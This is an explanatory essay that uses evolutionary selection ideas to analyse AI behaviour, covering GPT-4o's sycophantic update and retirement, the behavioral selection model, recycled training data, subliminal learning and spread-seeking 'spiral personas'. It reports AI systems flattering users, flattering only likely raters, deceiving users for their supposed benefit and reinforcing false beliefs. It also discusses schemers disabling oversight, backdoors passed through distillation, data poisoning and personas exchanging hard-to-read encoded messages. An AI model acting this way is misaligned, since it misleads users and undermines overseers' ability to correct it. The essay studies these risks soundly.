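By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

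OpenAI's accounts document two points at which users' approval favoured the update, the thumbs-based reward and the trial before launch. They do not establish how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no version trained without the new reward. It also does not say which earlier models users had rated. If the ratings were of older versions, flattery by one model helped to shape another. In the trial, users' approval of the new version's own responses counted in its favour.

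The withdrawal shows how much the timing of a judgment matters. Users rated the update well in a small trial, but OpenAI judged it poorly after watching it in general use for two days.

### The model that users wanted back

GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. The company told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace all the other models there. Users lost the older models as soon as they received the new one (Willison, 2025), and many protested. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, it was back in the model list for all paying users.

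Some people had become attached to GPT-4o's eager-to-please style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). They wanted a version other than the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. OpenAI (2026) later said it had reversed its decision because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

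It is therefore well documented that users' attachment helped keep a particular set of weights in service. The attachment varied between models, since users who had GPT-5 still missed GPT-4o, and GPT-4o benefited from it. But this does not show that anyone selected GPT-4o for its ability to cause attachment. Training gave the model its style before the protest, so the protest cannot explain how that style arose.

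Earlier selection might explain some of users' attachment to GPT-4o. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it usually ran trials that measured users' approval and use. If users preferred warmer versions in those trials, OpenAI may have kept making the model warmer, which could have increased attachment. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the results or said that it measured attachment.

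On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.1% would be about 800,000 people. The percentage may also understate the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so a share of all users would include people who could not choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

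OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the retirement date of 13 February but says that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers set up for their own purposes. It also says that the retired models remained available through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build their own products.

GPT-4o's style may have persisted in later models after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained an improved personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Whether or not the developers copied any of the weights, they were reproducing something users had liked. These changes did not keep GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT for long. It was removed on 11 March, while some customers could still use GPT-4o.

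### The behavioral selection model

The GPT-4o episode involved several kinds of selection, and they did not all favour the same behaviour. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model, a general way to reason about such cases. It is meant to predict which motivations an AI will end up with.

The unit of selection in the model is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences what it does, such as a tendency to agree with users. The reasoning starts from the actions that such a pattern leads the AI to take during training. The consequences of each action can be drawn as points joined by arrows in a causal graph. A flattering reply may lead to a thumbs up, which raises the reward, which strengthens the tendency to flatter. The same reply may also alarm a tester, who persuades the developer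 to retrain the AI.

One consequence in the graph is that the pattern has influence when people use the finished model. To compare patterns, one traces every route from each pattern's actions to that consequence and estimates how likely the pattern is to gain that influence. The most likely patterns are those whose actions do most to bring about their own influence. This resembles reasoning about a gene that spreads through its effects outside the body.

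For a chat model, suppose that a pattern has to survive training, a review before launch and the first weeks of use. With invented chances for each stage, the comparison might look like this:

| Pattern | Survives training | Passes review | Stays after launch | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 50% | 95% | 95% | 45% |
| Flatters everyone | 90% | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Flatters only users likely to reward it | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |

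Flattering everyone does best in training but worst overall, because people notice it. Selective flattery does best overall because it earns extra approval and people seldom notice it. This result depends on the numbers used, which nobody has measured for a real model. The calculation shows why it isn't enough to ask which behaviour gets the highest reward.

The same behaviour can also come from different motivations, and Mallen and Shlegeris describe three. A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something close to it, such as reward. A schemer tries to be selected so that it will have the power to pursue some other long-term goal. A kludge has a collection of simpler aims that happened to work in training, such as saying what the user wants to hear. Wilsson's beavers behaved like kludges when they responded to the sound of running water instead of to a leak.

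If all three are equally good at getting selected, they will behave alike in training, and we can't tell from the graph which one the model has. They may behave very differently afterwards. A kludge would probably go on flattering people even where nobody was rating it. A fitness-seeker might find new ways to raise its score, and a schemer might try to disable the systems people use to oversee it.

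When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write private notes before it replied, the model almost always justified harmful advice in them as good for the user. In many of the notes, it was also willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. But such notes may not reflect the process that produced the reply, so they are weak evidence of the model's motive.

The behavioral selection model also counts some effects that Dawkins's criterion excludes. If users' affection keeps a model in service, the patterns in that model keep their influence, even if training never favoured them for causing affection. Dawkins would call the affection a by-product until selection had acted on it. The distinction may matter less for predicting how AI systems will behave next year than for explaining beavers' dams.

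Mallen later conceded that the original account had left out some important influences, and he stressed reflection most. An AI that can think about its own motivations may revise them, and he wrote that this might turn out to be the main cause of AIs' motivations. Selection could still explain how the AI became capable of reflection, but not necessarily which motivations that reflection would produce.

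Mallen also expects cultural processes to matter. Much of what people want comes from the culture they live in rather than directly from selection on their ancestors' behaviour. Something similar could happen among AIs that pass ideas to one another, or when users spread a chatbot's persona from one conversation to the next. He thinks current systems are still too unstable for this to go very far, because they tend to lose coherence and accumulate errors over long stretches of work.

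Finally, an AI's motivations may change during deployment, especially if it has a better memory, keeps learning or gains some control over how it learns. The original graph assumes that selection happens in training and its results appear in deployment. Memory already makes that division a little less clear. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user's feedback, combined with a chatbot's memory of that user, could teach it harmful behaviour that it shows only to them.

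## Model outputs that return as training data

OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the company deliberately let one model influence later ones. A model can also affect later models without anyone intending it, because people post its answers on the web and developers collect web pages as training data. Sometimes developers train one model on another's output on purpose. Later models also learn from what people write about AI systems in news reports, fiction and research papers.

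An effect on later models meets Dawkins's criterion only if it favours whatever caused it. For a beaver's dam, the test was whether the builder's offspring occupied the pond next. The criterion is harder to apply to models, because a company's next model may descend from the same weights, a competitor's model may acquire the same behaviour with different weights, and a piece of text may spread through both. An effect that helps the weights, the behaviour or the text to spread may not help the other two.

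### A pool that every developer draws from

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed published descriptions of large language models to find where their training text came from. GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all used parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. When companies updated a model, they seem to have kept some of the old data and added newly collected pages, though descriptions published after 2023 give few details. The newer pages include a lot of AI-written text, up to 40% on popular sites such as Quora by one estimate Vu and colleagues cite.

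Companies collect pages from the same web, so each company's models learn from the outputs of its competitors' models as well as its own. Suppose one company improves its model's maths by training it on a private collection of problems. Users post the model's solutions, and a rival's next model learns from them. The first company's work then benefits its rival too, much as a beaver's dam creates a pond that helps every beaver in the area. Vu and colleagues analysed this kind of exchange mathematically and in experiments with language models. They found that models could gain when other models' text contained things missing from their own training data, but that their performance on shared tasks could also become more alike.

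A habit of writing can still spread through the shared pool, even if no company gains from it. Suppose that each new model uses a certain style as often as the style appears in its training data, which is 10% of the time at first. Suppose also that people are twice as likely to post an answer in this style as any other answer. The formula for the dam-building allele then gives the style's share of the newly posted text, with a = 2 and b = 1:

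| Generation | Training on newly posted model text only | Training on 80% older human text and 20% new model text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 12.4% |

In the right-hand column, the style's share of the older human text stays at 10%, which keeps the style from spreading much further. In both columns, every company's models change in the same way, so there is selection among styles but not among models.

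Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, propose that agreeableness is spreading through recycled text. They gathered the results of personality questionnaires that other researchers had given to 31 language models, released between 2020 and 2025. After scaling each trait to run from 0 to 1, they combined the traits into a score for social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a way that wins approval:

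score = (openness + conscientiousness + agreeableness − neuroticism − extraversion + 2) / 5.

The score rose by about 0.047 a year, and this trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. But over the same period, companies began training chat models directly on people's approval, which could produce the same rise without any recycled text. The comparison can't separate the two causes, and Cadei and Internò say the hypothesis remains conceptual.

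### Copies that get worse

Recycled text can also damage the models that learn from it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each version of a model learns from the previous version's output, later versions gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data and can end up producing nonsense. Researchers call this model collapse.

Chance alone can start the loss of rare content when models train on model outputs. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird. Even if a model reproduces that rate exactly, a sample of 1,000 of its documents will contain no mention of the bird 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that learns only from a sample without the bird will never mention it, and neither will its successors. Small populations lose rare alleles in the same way, through genetic drift.

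Collapse in this form requires developers to replace all their old data with model output at every step, which Vu and colleagues consider unrealistic. Later researchers found that the error stays limited if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. The simplest case is a "model" that only estimates an average. If each version learns only from a fresh batch of numbers that the last version generated, it adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherits. The variance of the error after t generations is then t times that of the first model. If developers keep every batch, the k-th model averages over k batches, so the newest batch moves its estimate by only 1/k of that batch's error. The variance, as a multiple of the first model's, is then

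1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times the first model's if developers discard the old batches and 1.63 times if they keep them. Vu and colleagues mention recent work claiming that the same limit holds for all models. They think that developers in practice keep some old data and take a sample of the rest, which also avoids collapse.

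Model collapse does not benefit the model whose output causes it. The output becomes training data for the model's successor and makes it worse, and a developer who compares that successor with a model trained on better data will discard it. If every developer collects the same bad text, all their models get worse together, and comparing them does not lead developers to discard any of them.

### A preference passed on in numbers

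A reader could in principle spot a recycled style in a model's outputs, or notice that they no longer mention a rare bird. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. It happens in distillation, where a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

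In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model instructed to love owls. It produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining numbers. The student also developed a preference for owls.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals, using 10,000 number sequences each time. Before training, their student, a small Alibaba model called Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it did so in up to 50.4%. But the result depended on details with no obvious connection to wolves. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the model's own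 weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rate also fell from 50.4% to 19.9% when the name in the model's standing instructions was Qwen during training and ChatGPT during the test. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile artefact of the training method.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Teachers can also pass on more than animal preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers' *subliminal learning* experiments have transmitted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

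The copying is inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's preference often makes the student more likely to have similar preferences, as well as the same one. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, some wolf-trained students named the wolverine as their favourite animal.

### Why the student usually has to be a relative

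Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, the trained network the developers started from. A hypothetical model with only two weights, u and v, shows why.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, that both start at 0. The next number it outputs is u + v, and its liking for owls is v. Setting v to 1 in a copy of this model makes a teacher that likes owls and outputs 1. A second copy, the student, is then trained to output 1 as well. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because both affect the number equally, and it stops when each is ½. The student now matches the teacher's number and has acquired half of its liking for owls, without any training text about owls. A student with a different base model, whose number is u − v, would match the teacher's number with u at ½ and v at −½, so it would slightly dislike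 owls.

For real models, Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for this shift inside two models. Instructing a model to love an animal changes its internal activity in roughly one direction, and training a student on numbers generated by the instructed model changes the student's activity in a similar way. Another model may represent the same animal by a different direction. When the researchers shifted OLMo's activity along its own direction for a trait, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that another model, Qwen, had generated with that trait.

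Tang and colleagues tested how strict the requirement is. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in known ways, and trained thousands of students with various settings. They counted the students that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student. The controls had learned from numbers produced by a model with no added preference. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students above all the controls.

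| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

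Unrelated models can therefore pass on a preference through numbers, but the effect is usually much weaker.

If only related models can pick up a trait from a piece of text, only they can benefit from it, as if a beaver's pond could be used only by the builder's offspring. On the web, such text would pass the trait to models built on the same base, and mostly not to competitors' models.

That would be a form of inheritance, but it isn't yet selection. In these experiments, the researchers decided how many students each teacher had, and a teacher's preference for owls didn't affect whether they chose it. Developers normally choose a teacher because it is good at something, such as mathematics, and its students may inherit its preferences along with that skill. In Sober's terms, there would be selection of the preference but not selection for it. A trait would meet Dawkins's criterion if it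 made developers more likely to choose a model with that trait as a teacher. For example, a pleasing manner might do that if developers chose teachers by users' ratings.

The advantage for related models also depends on the distillation method. In another method, the student generates the text itself, and the teacher supplies the probability of each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a base model with this method, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The student receives much more information this way, including the probability that the teacher assigns to the animal's name. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one once the researchers excluded animal names.

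### What people write about AI

Models also learn from descriptions of other models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models more likely to misbehave, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on at least 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

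The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Two versions were trained on about 1% extra text, in which other language models described AI systems in situations like those in one set of questions. A second set covered situations that the extra text did not, to test whether the effect carried over.

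| Training data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than adding bad ones, whose effect did not carry over to the second set. Part of the difference remained after further training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. These figures come from choices between two written options, which may not match what a model would do if it could act.

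Reports of a model's misbehaviour could teach later models to behave in the same way. Any developer who collected the reports would get this effect, so it would not particularly favour the misbehaving model's own descendants. In this experiment, bad examples had only a small effect, which did not survive the later training. Good examples had a stronger effect, but people seldom report that a chatbot did what it should. The researchers had to commission the good examples, so the result suggests a promising training method but is not evidence of a feedback loop.

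Descriptions of users can matter as well. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used a language model to write four sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use AI. The sets differed only in the users' main motive, which was to help others, exploit others, advance themselves legitimately or simply finish the task. They then trained a separate copy of a larger Qwen model on each set.

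The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. In a trust game, it could send up to $10 to another player, who received triple the amount sent and could return some of it. It sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. Despite this suspicion, it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did.

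When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the documents' view of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The text about misbehaving AI that Tice and colleagues released did not have this effect.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this could become a feedback loop, because companies publish reports on how people use their models and those reports can become training data. Whether the loop would favour suspicion depends on how companies produce the reports. If a company had a suspicious model classify its users' requests, the report would exaggerate how many users were exploitative, and the next model might learn to be even more suspicious. Suspicion would then help cause its own spread, especially among that company's models if the company relied on the report more than others did. If people classified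 the requests instead, the model's suspicion would not affect the report in this way. The experiment tested only the step from text to model, so the rest of the loop is a conjecture.

### The spiral personas of 2025

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting text meant to influence future models. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit.

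In a typical case, the change began in April 2025, and the user later reported that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened". It had taken on a persona, a character with a consistent way of speaking, that claimed to be self-aware. These characters wrote at length about spirals and recursion, so Lopez calls them "spiral personas". Over the next few months, many of the users came to post little except text their chatbots wrote.

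Many also took up projects that could spread the personas. They shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which describe a particular persona in enough detail to restore it later or in another model. Some set up forums and websites. Others published manifestos, often explicitly to get the ideas into the training data of the next generation of models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced the expected kind of persona.

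Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Because the rise came before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew that month, Lopez suspects an earlier update, from 27 March. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

These observations show that the pattern existed, but not how common it was or what caused it. Lopez collected the cases by hand from public posts, so people who kept their personas private are missing. Lopez had few complete transcripts, so it is hard to tell how much of the behavior users had asked for. Lopez lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group, and these traits may be common among people who post in such forums. The evidence that a given persona came from GPT-4o was often circumstantial.

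Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced users' false beliefs, though many cases looked fairly harmless. A commenter replied that the comparison to parasites leaves out the users' reasons. Someone who believes a conscious being needs help will naturally post on its behalf, so an explanation must cover what in the text makes people believe this. Lopez answered that a host can act from good motives and still spread a parasite.

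Both points seem right, and they are compatible. A cuckoo chick's calls work because of how reed warblers respond to begging, so explaining why a warbler feeds the chick requires understanding that response as well as knowing which genes benefit.

### The persona as a symptom

Lopez treats the persona as the thing that acts. Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* (2026) that the replicator is a pattern of information that can pass through both people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. Like a virus, the pattern can do nothing without a host. In Dawkins's terms, the persona and the user's posts would be the pattern's extended phenotype if they help it spread, as a caterpillar's death in the treetop may help a baculovirus spread.

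On this view, a persona's apparent intentions are weak evidence about the pattern behind it. A persona may ask only for friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads at the user's expense. The pattern could even spread more easily because the persona seems kind or seems to suffer.

Douglas's distinction also applies to the manifestos. A manifesto in the training data helps the pattern if later models produce more text of the same kind, but it doesn't help GPT-4o's weights, since a model from any company might learn from it. The experiments by Tice and colleagues make this effect on later models plausible, but they added more than 5 billion tokens. If 1,000 people had each posted 100,000 tokens of spiral text, the total would be 100 million, or 0.02% of a training set of 500 billion. Douglas points to research on data poisoning, in which people plant text to change a model's behaviour.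 The amount of text needed for poisoning does not grow with the size of the training set, so a small share might still be enough.

Douglas also borrows the idea that a parasite's route to new hosts affects how much harm it does to its present one:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm that selection would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back for months | Low |
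| Posts on forums | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Text in training data | To upload the text once | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Little or nothing | No selection against harming people |

### Predictions for late 2026

Douglas therefore predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year. Some would suit long relationships and others rapid posting, and their audiences would differ. Finding that the personas still looked much alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, while finding individual personas that used several routes at once would weaken the comparison with parasites.

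The other predictions are less tied to a date. Features that help a pattern spread, such as pleas for continuity or for AI rights, should become common, while spirals and alchemical symbols should drift or be replaced. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Cases should also divide into very mild and very harmful ones, though Douglas is particularly unsure of this.

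It is now late 2026, but some of these predictions would barely support the theory even if they came true. Lopez had already found personas converging on AI rights and continuity in 2025, and exchanging messages in an encoding that most people can't read. The prediction of separate strains is a better test, because the projects Lopez described often combined several ways of spreading, and selection should have begun to separate them. A fair test would repeat Lopez's search and check whether the personas now specialise.

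A year may also be too short. If a seed takes a week to pass from one user to the next, it can go through about 50 generations in a year, whereas a manifesto completes a generation only when a developer trains a new model. Douglas accepts that strains may take longer to appear if few people are involved. The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 also complicates the test, because it changed conditions for many personas at once. A decline or a new style since then could come from the change of model, even without selection among patterns.

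### Did GPT-4o's training produce the personas directly?

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* offered an explanation that doesn't need a replicator. Vague spiritual writing is common in training data, and some people find it extremely engaging. A model trained to increase engagement or approval could learn to produce such writing when a conversation was already heading that way, and then to steer receptive users towards it. The commenter also considered a model that gradually made users more receptive, but thought this was still beyond GPT-4o, because training would have to reward it for effects months later.

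On this account, each persona arises afresh from the model's weights, much as Wilsson's young beavers built dams without having seen one. That fits several things Lopez reported. Cases increased suddenly, GPT-4o seemed to produce the personas without a special prompt, and the main themes appeared independently in many conversations. Some users were upset to find that others had the same "insights". The decline in August, when GPT-4o became unavailable, also fits.

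This explanation doesn't fully fit the timing, though. OpenAI released the update that it says added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down in late April 2025, after the personas had begun to multiply. To explain the earlier personas, previous training must have favoured the same behaviour, which is possible but not documented.

GPT-4o's training also can't fully explain why seeds worked on GPT-5 or how users moved personas to other companies' models. Perhaps GPT-4o's training produced many of the personas, and copying text then helped some of them persist elsewhere.

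For selection to have shaped the text, seeds must be copied and must also differ in ways that affect how often people pass them on, and any resulting advantage must go to the seed that caused it. Lopez found that some seeds work and others don't, but did not measure whether the ones that work spread further. A successful seed may also bring out a persona that writes a new seed in quite different words. If the new seed resembles the old one no more than it resembles other spiral texts, the old seed has helped spiral writing in general but gained no advantage over other seeds.

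## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI fails

The three questions that test for an extended phenotype apply to both a beaver's dam and a chatbot seed, so one table can hold all seven cases. In the table, "shown" means an experiment or a documented decision answers the question for a real organism or trained model. "Plausible" means the evidence is indirect, and "unsupported" means published work shows at most that it could happen.

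| Case and outside effect | Varies with inherited differences? | Changes how well the variants spread? | Benefit goes to the variant responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beavers: dam and pond | Plausible: untaught beavers build, but nobody has traced an allele | Plausible: deep water protects the lodge | Plausible: families use their own ponds |
| Oldfield mice: long burrow | Shown: crosses traced part of the length to regions of DNA | Plausible: little other shelter in open fields | Plausible: the digger and its relatives nest there |
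| Spongy moth virus: caterpillar dies high up | Shown: removing and restoring *egt* changed the height | Plausible: particles fall on more leaves | Plausible: less so if strains share a caterpillar |
| Fungus-growing termites: ventilated mound | Plausible: two species build differently at one site | Plausible: the nest needs fresh air | Plausible: a colony is mostly one family |
| Recommenders: changed tastes or opinions | Plausible: X's algorithm shifted opinions | Unsupported outside simulations | Unsupported outside simulations |
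| Chat models: approval and attachment | Shown: Meta's models earned different numbers of hearts | Shown: attachment helped bring GPT-4o back | Shown once: users who missed GPT-4o got GPT-4o |
| Recycled outputs: traits of later models | Shown: students picked up their teachers' preferences | Unsupported: researchers chose the teachers | Unsupported: rivals train on the same web |

The parasite row uses the virus because the evidence for that case is the strongest. The answer to the first question would be weaker for thick snail shells or boldness in *Toxoplasma*-infected mice, since nobody has traced either effect to a parasite gene.

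The first question has the best answers in the animal rows because researchers can cross mice or delete a virus gene in a laboratory. To answer the second, they would have to count surviving young or newly infected caterpillars in the wild. To answer the third, they would also have to know what else uses the pond, the burrow or the host.

Developers could answer all three more easily, because they can keep every version of a model, rerun its training with one thing changed, and record why they chose one version over another. OpenAI has published part of such a record for GPT-4o. Platforms have published much less about how they choose between recommenders, so "unsupported" in that row may only mean that outsiders have been unable to check.

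The chat row has the most complete evidence but involves very little selection. OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back was a single choice among a few models, and it didn't make any of them more lovable. Dam-building presumably took many rounds of selection, each working on the results of the last. The grades in the table therefore reflect the evidence for each effect and give little indication of how much selection has shaped it.

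### Feedback without selection

All seven effects can feed back by changing the conditions under which their causes, or those causes' successors, later compete or train. It is much harder to show that selection favoured any of them.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes the difference exact. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to compare evolution with machine learning. If θ is the value of some trait, its average in a population changes by

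Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ),

where w is each variant's success relative to the average. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes in the trait between a variant and its copies, such as biased mutation.

If a beaver dam creates a pond that helps every beaver in the valley equally, the pond adds nothing to the covariance between reproductive success and dam height, so selection does not favour the dam. But the pond may still change the covariance between reproductive success and tail width, and so affect how selection acts on tails.

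Two imagined experiments would separate these effects. The first is to break one family's dam and leave its neighbours' dams intact, which would show what a dam does for its builders. The second, described earlier, is to break every dam in the valley, which would show how dams affect beavers' later evolution.

A platform that compares several recommenders could do something similar. If it gave one version fresh users before each comparison, the platform would learn whether that version's influence on its users had been helping it beat the others. Giving every version fresh users would show how much altered users had been shaping all of them. With ordinary retraining, altered users would have shaped every version even though no version had beaten a rival by altering them.

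### Is gradient descent selection at all?

The comparison so far assumes that training selects among variants, but one could object that gradient descent does not. Evolution needs a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of copies. Gradient descent has one set of weights, and a computer calculates which way to move each of them. Copies of a finished model are also normally exact, whereas natural selection depends on occasional copying errors for new variants. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, though, cites a rate in plant and animal cells of at most about one lasting error per ten billion DNA letters copied.

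Selection and gradient descent are mathematically closer than this suggests. Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of success on the trait. Suppose a population has three equally common variants, with trait values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and relative success of 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02. The slope is 0.2 and the variance is 0.0067, so selection raises the average by about 0.0013. Gradient descent on a single model at 1.0, with the same slope and a learning rate of 0.0067, takes the same step, because the learning rate multiplies the slope just as the variance does.

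Frank's general formula for both is Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is the slope, M rescales the step, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the formula classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary process, if any, would carry them out.

Grimmer's alternative starts with a large asexual population that evolves without chance effects, and follows one small group inside it. Mutation adds variance μ² in each generation. Any part of this that doesn't widen the group has to appear as a random jump in the group's average. For a single trait, the variance of the jump is approximately

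W = μ² − (V′ − V),

where V and V′ are the group's variance before and after. If mutation adds 0.010 and the group's variance rises from 0.050 to 0.056, the jump has a variance of 0.004. Grimmer proves that ordinary gradient descent with noise of this kind is a faithful simulation of asexual evolution. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, needs a change to its momentum term first.

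Despite these results, a training run is not a population. An engineer picks the learning rate, whereas a population's variance depends on how its members differ, and a population of identical members stops evolving. Developers also don't normally add Grimmer's noise. The objection is therefore right about what happens inside the computer.

But what the score depends on matters more for the boundary of an extended phenotype. If a population of models competed to predict last year's clicks, selection would ignore their effects on users, just as gradient descent does. A beaver's score, by contrast, is the number of its young that survive, and its dam affects that number because the dam and the young are in the same valley.

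Gradient descent can also learn much more than natural selection can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of catastrophe from advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, points out that natural selection had to fit what it learned about building humans into about 750 megabytes of DNA, gaining only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates a change to billions of weights from every batch of text, so it can store many narrow habits where natural selection would tend to find one simple rule. This may help explain how the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat 2% of users differently.

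### Selection among runs, models and products

Whether or not a gradient step counts as selection, developers also compare whole training runs and models, and customers compare products. These comparisons meet the three conditions for natural selection that Lewontin set out in 1970: variants differ, some do better than others, and their successors resemble them. Models differ because developers start them from different random weights, give them data in a different order or change their design on purpose. These differences count because Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to come from copying errors.

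Boudry and Friederich accept that these minimal conditions hold but argue that little follows from them. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. AI development is less Darwinian because engineers make large planned changes, copy ideas from competitors and choose with some foresight. Boudry and Friederich compare it to domestication, in which people control which animals breed. They add that domestication can also produce dangerous animals, such as dogs bred to fight.

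When competitors copy each other, they also weaken the link in the third question, because a chatbot's warm manner can spread to rivals' models without helping the original weights.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that it helps to describe domesticated traits from the gene's point of view. Breeders' tastes already explain a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, without the claim that the dog's genes use the ears to manipulate breeders. This objection is fair when breeders know what they are choosing. But Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks more like this kind of selection. OpenAI chose a version that users rated well and got more flattery than it wanted. In such cases, it is useful to ask which effects on people helped a version to be chosen, because the people choosing may not know.

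*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) gives another reason why controlled breeding can go wrong. Developers judge a complex system by its behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to test for. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but 100 million conversations after release would contain about 1,000 failures.

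### Which effects each process can register

One example shows how the processes differ. A student asks a chatbot for help with an essay, and the chatbot writes the essay instead of explaining how to write it. The student is pleased and asks for more finished essays later in the conversation. The student renews the chatbot subscription the next month and fails an exam in June.
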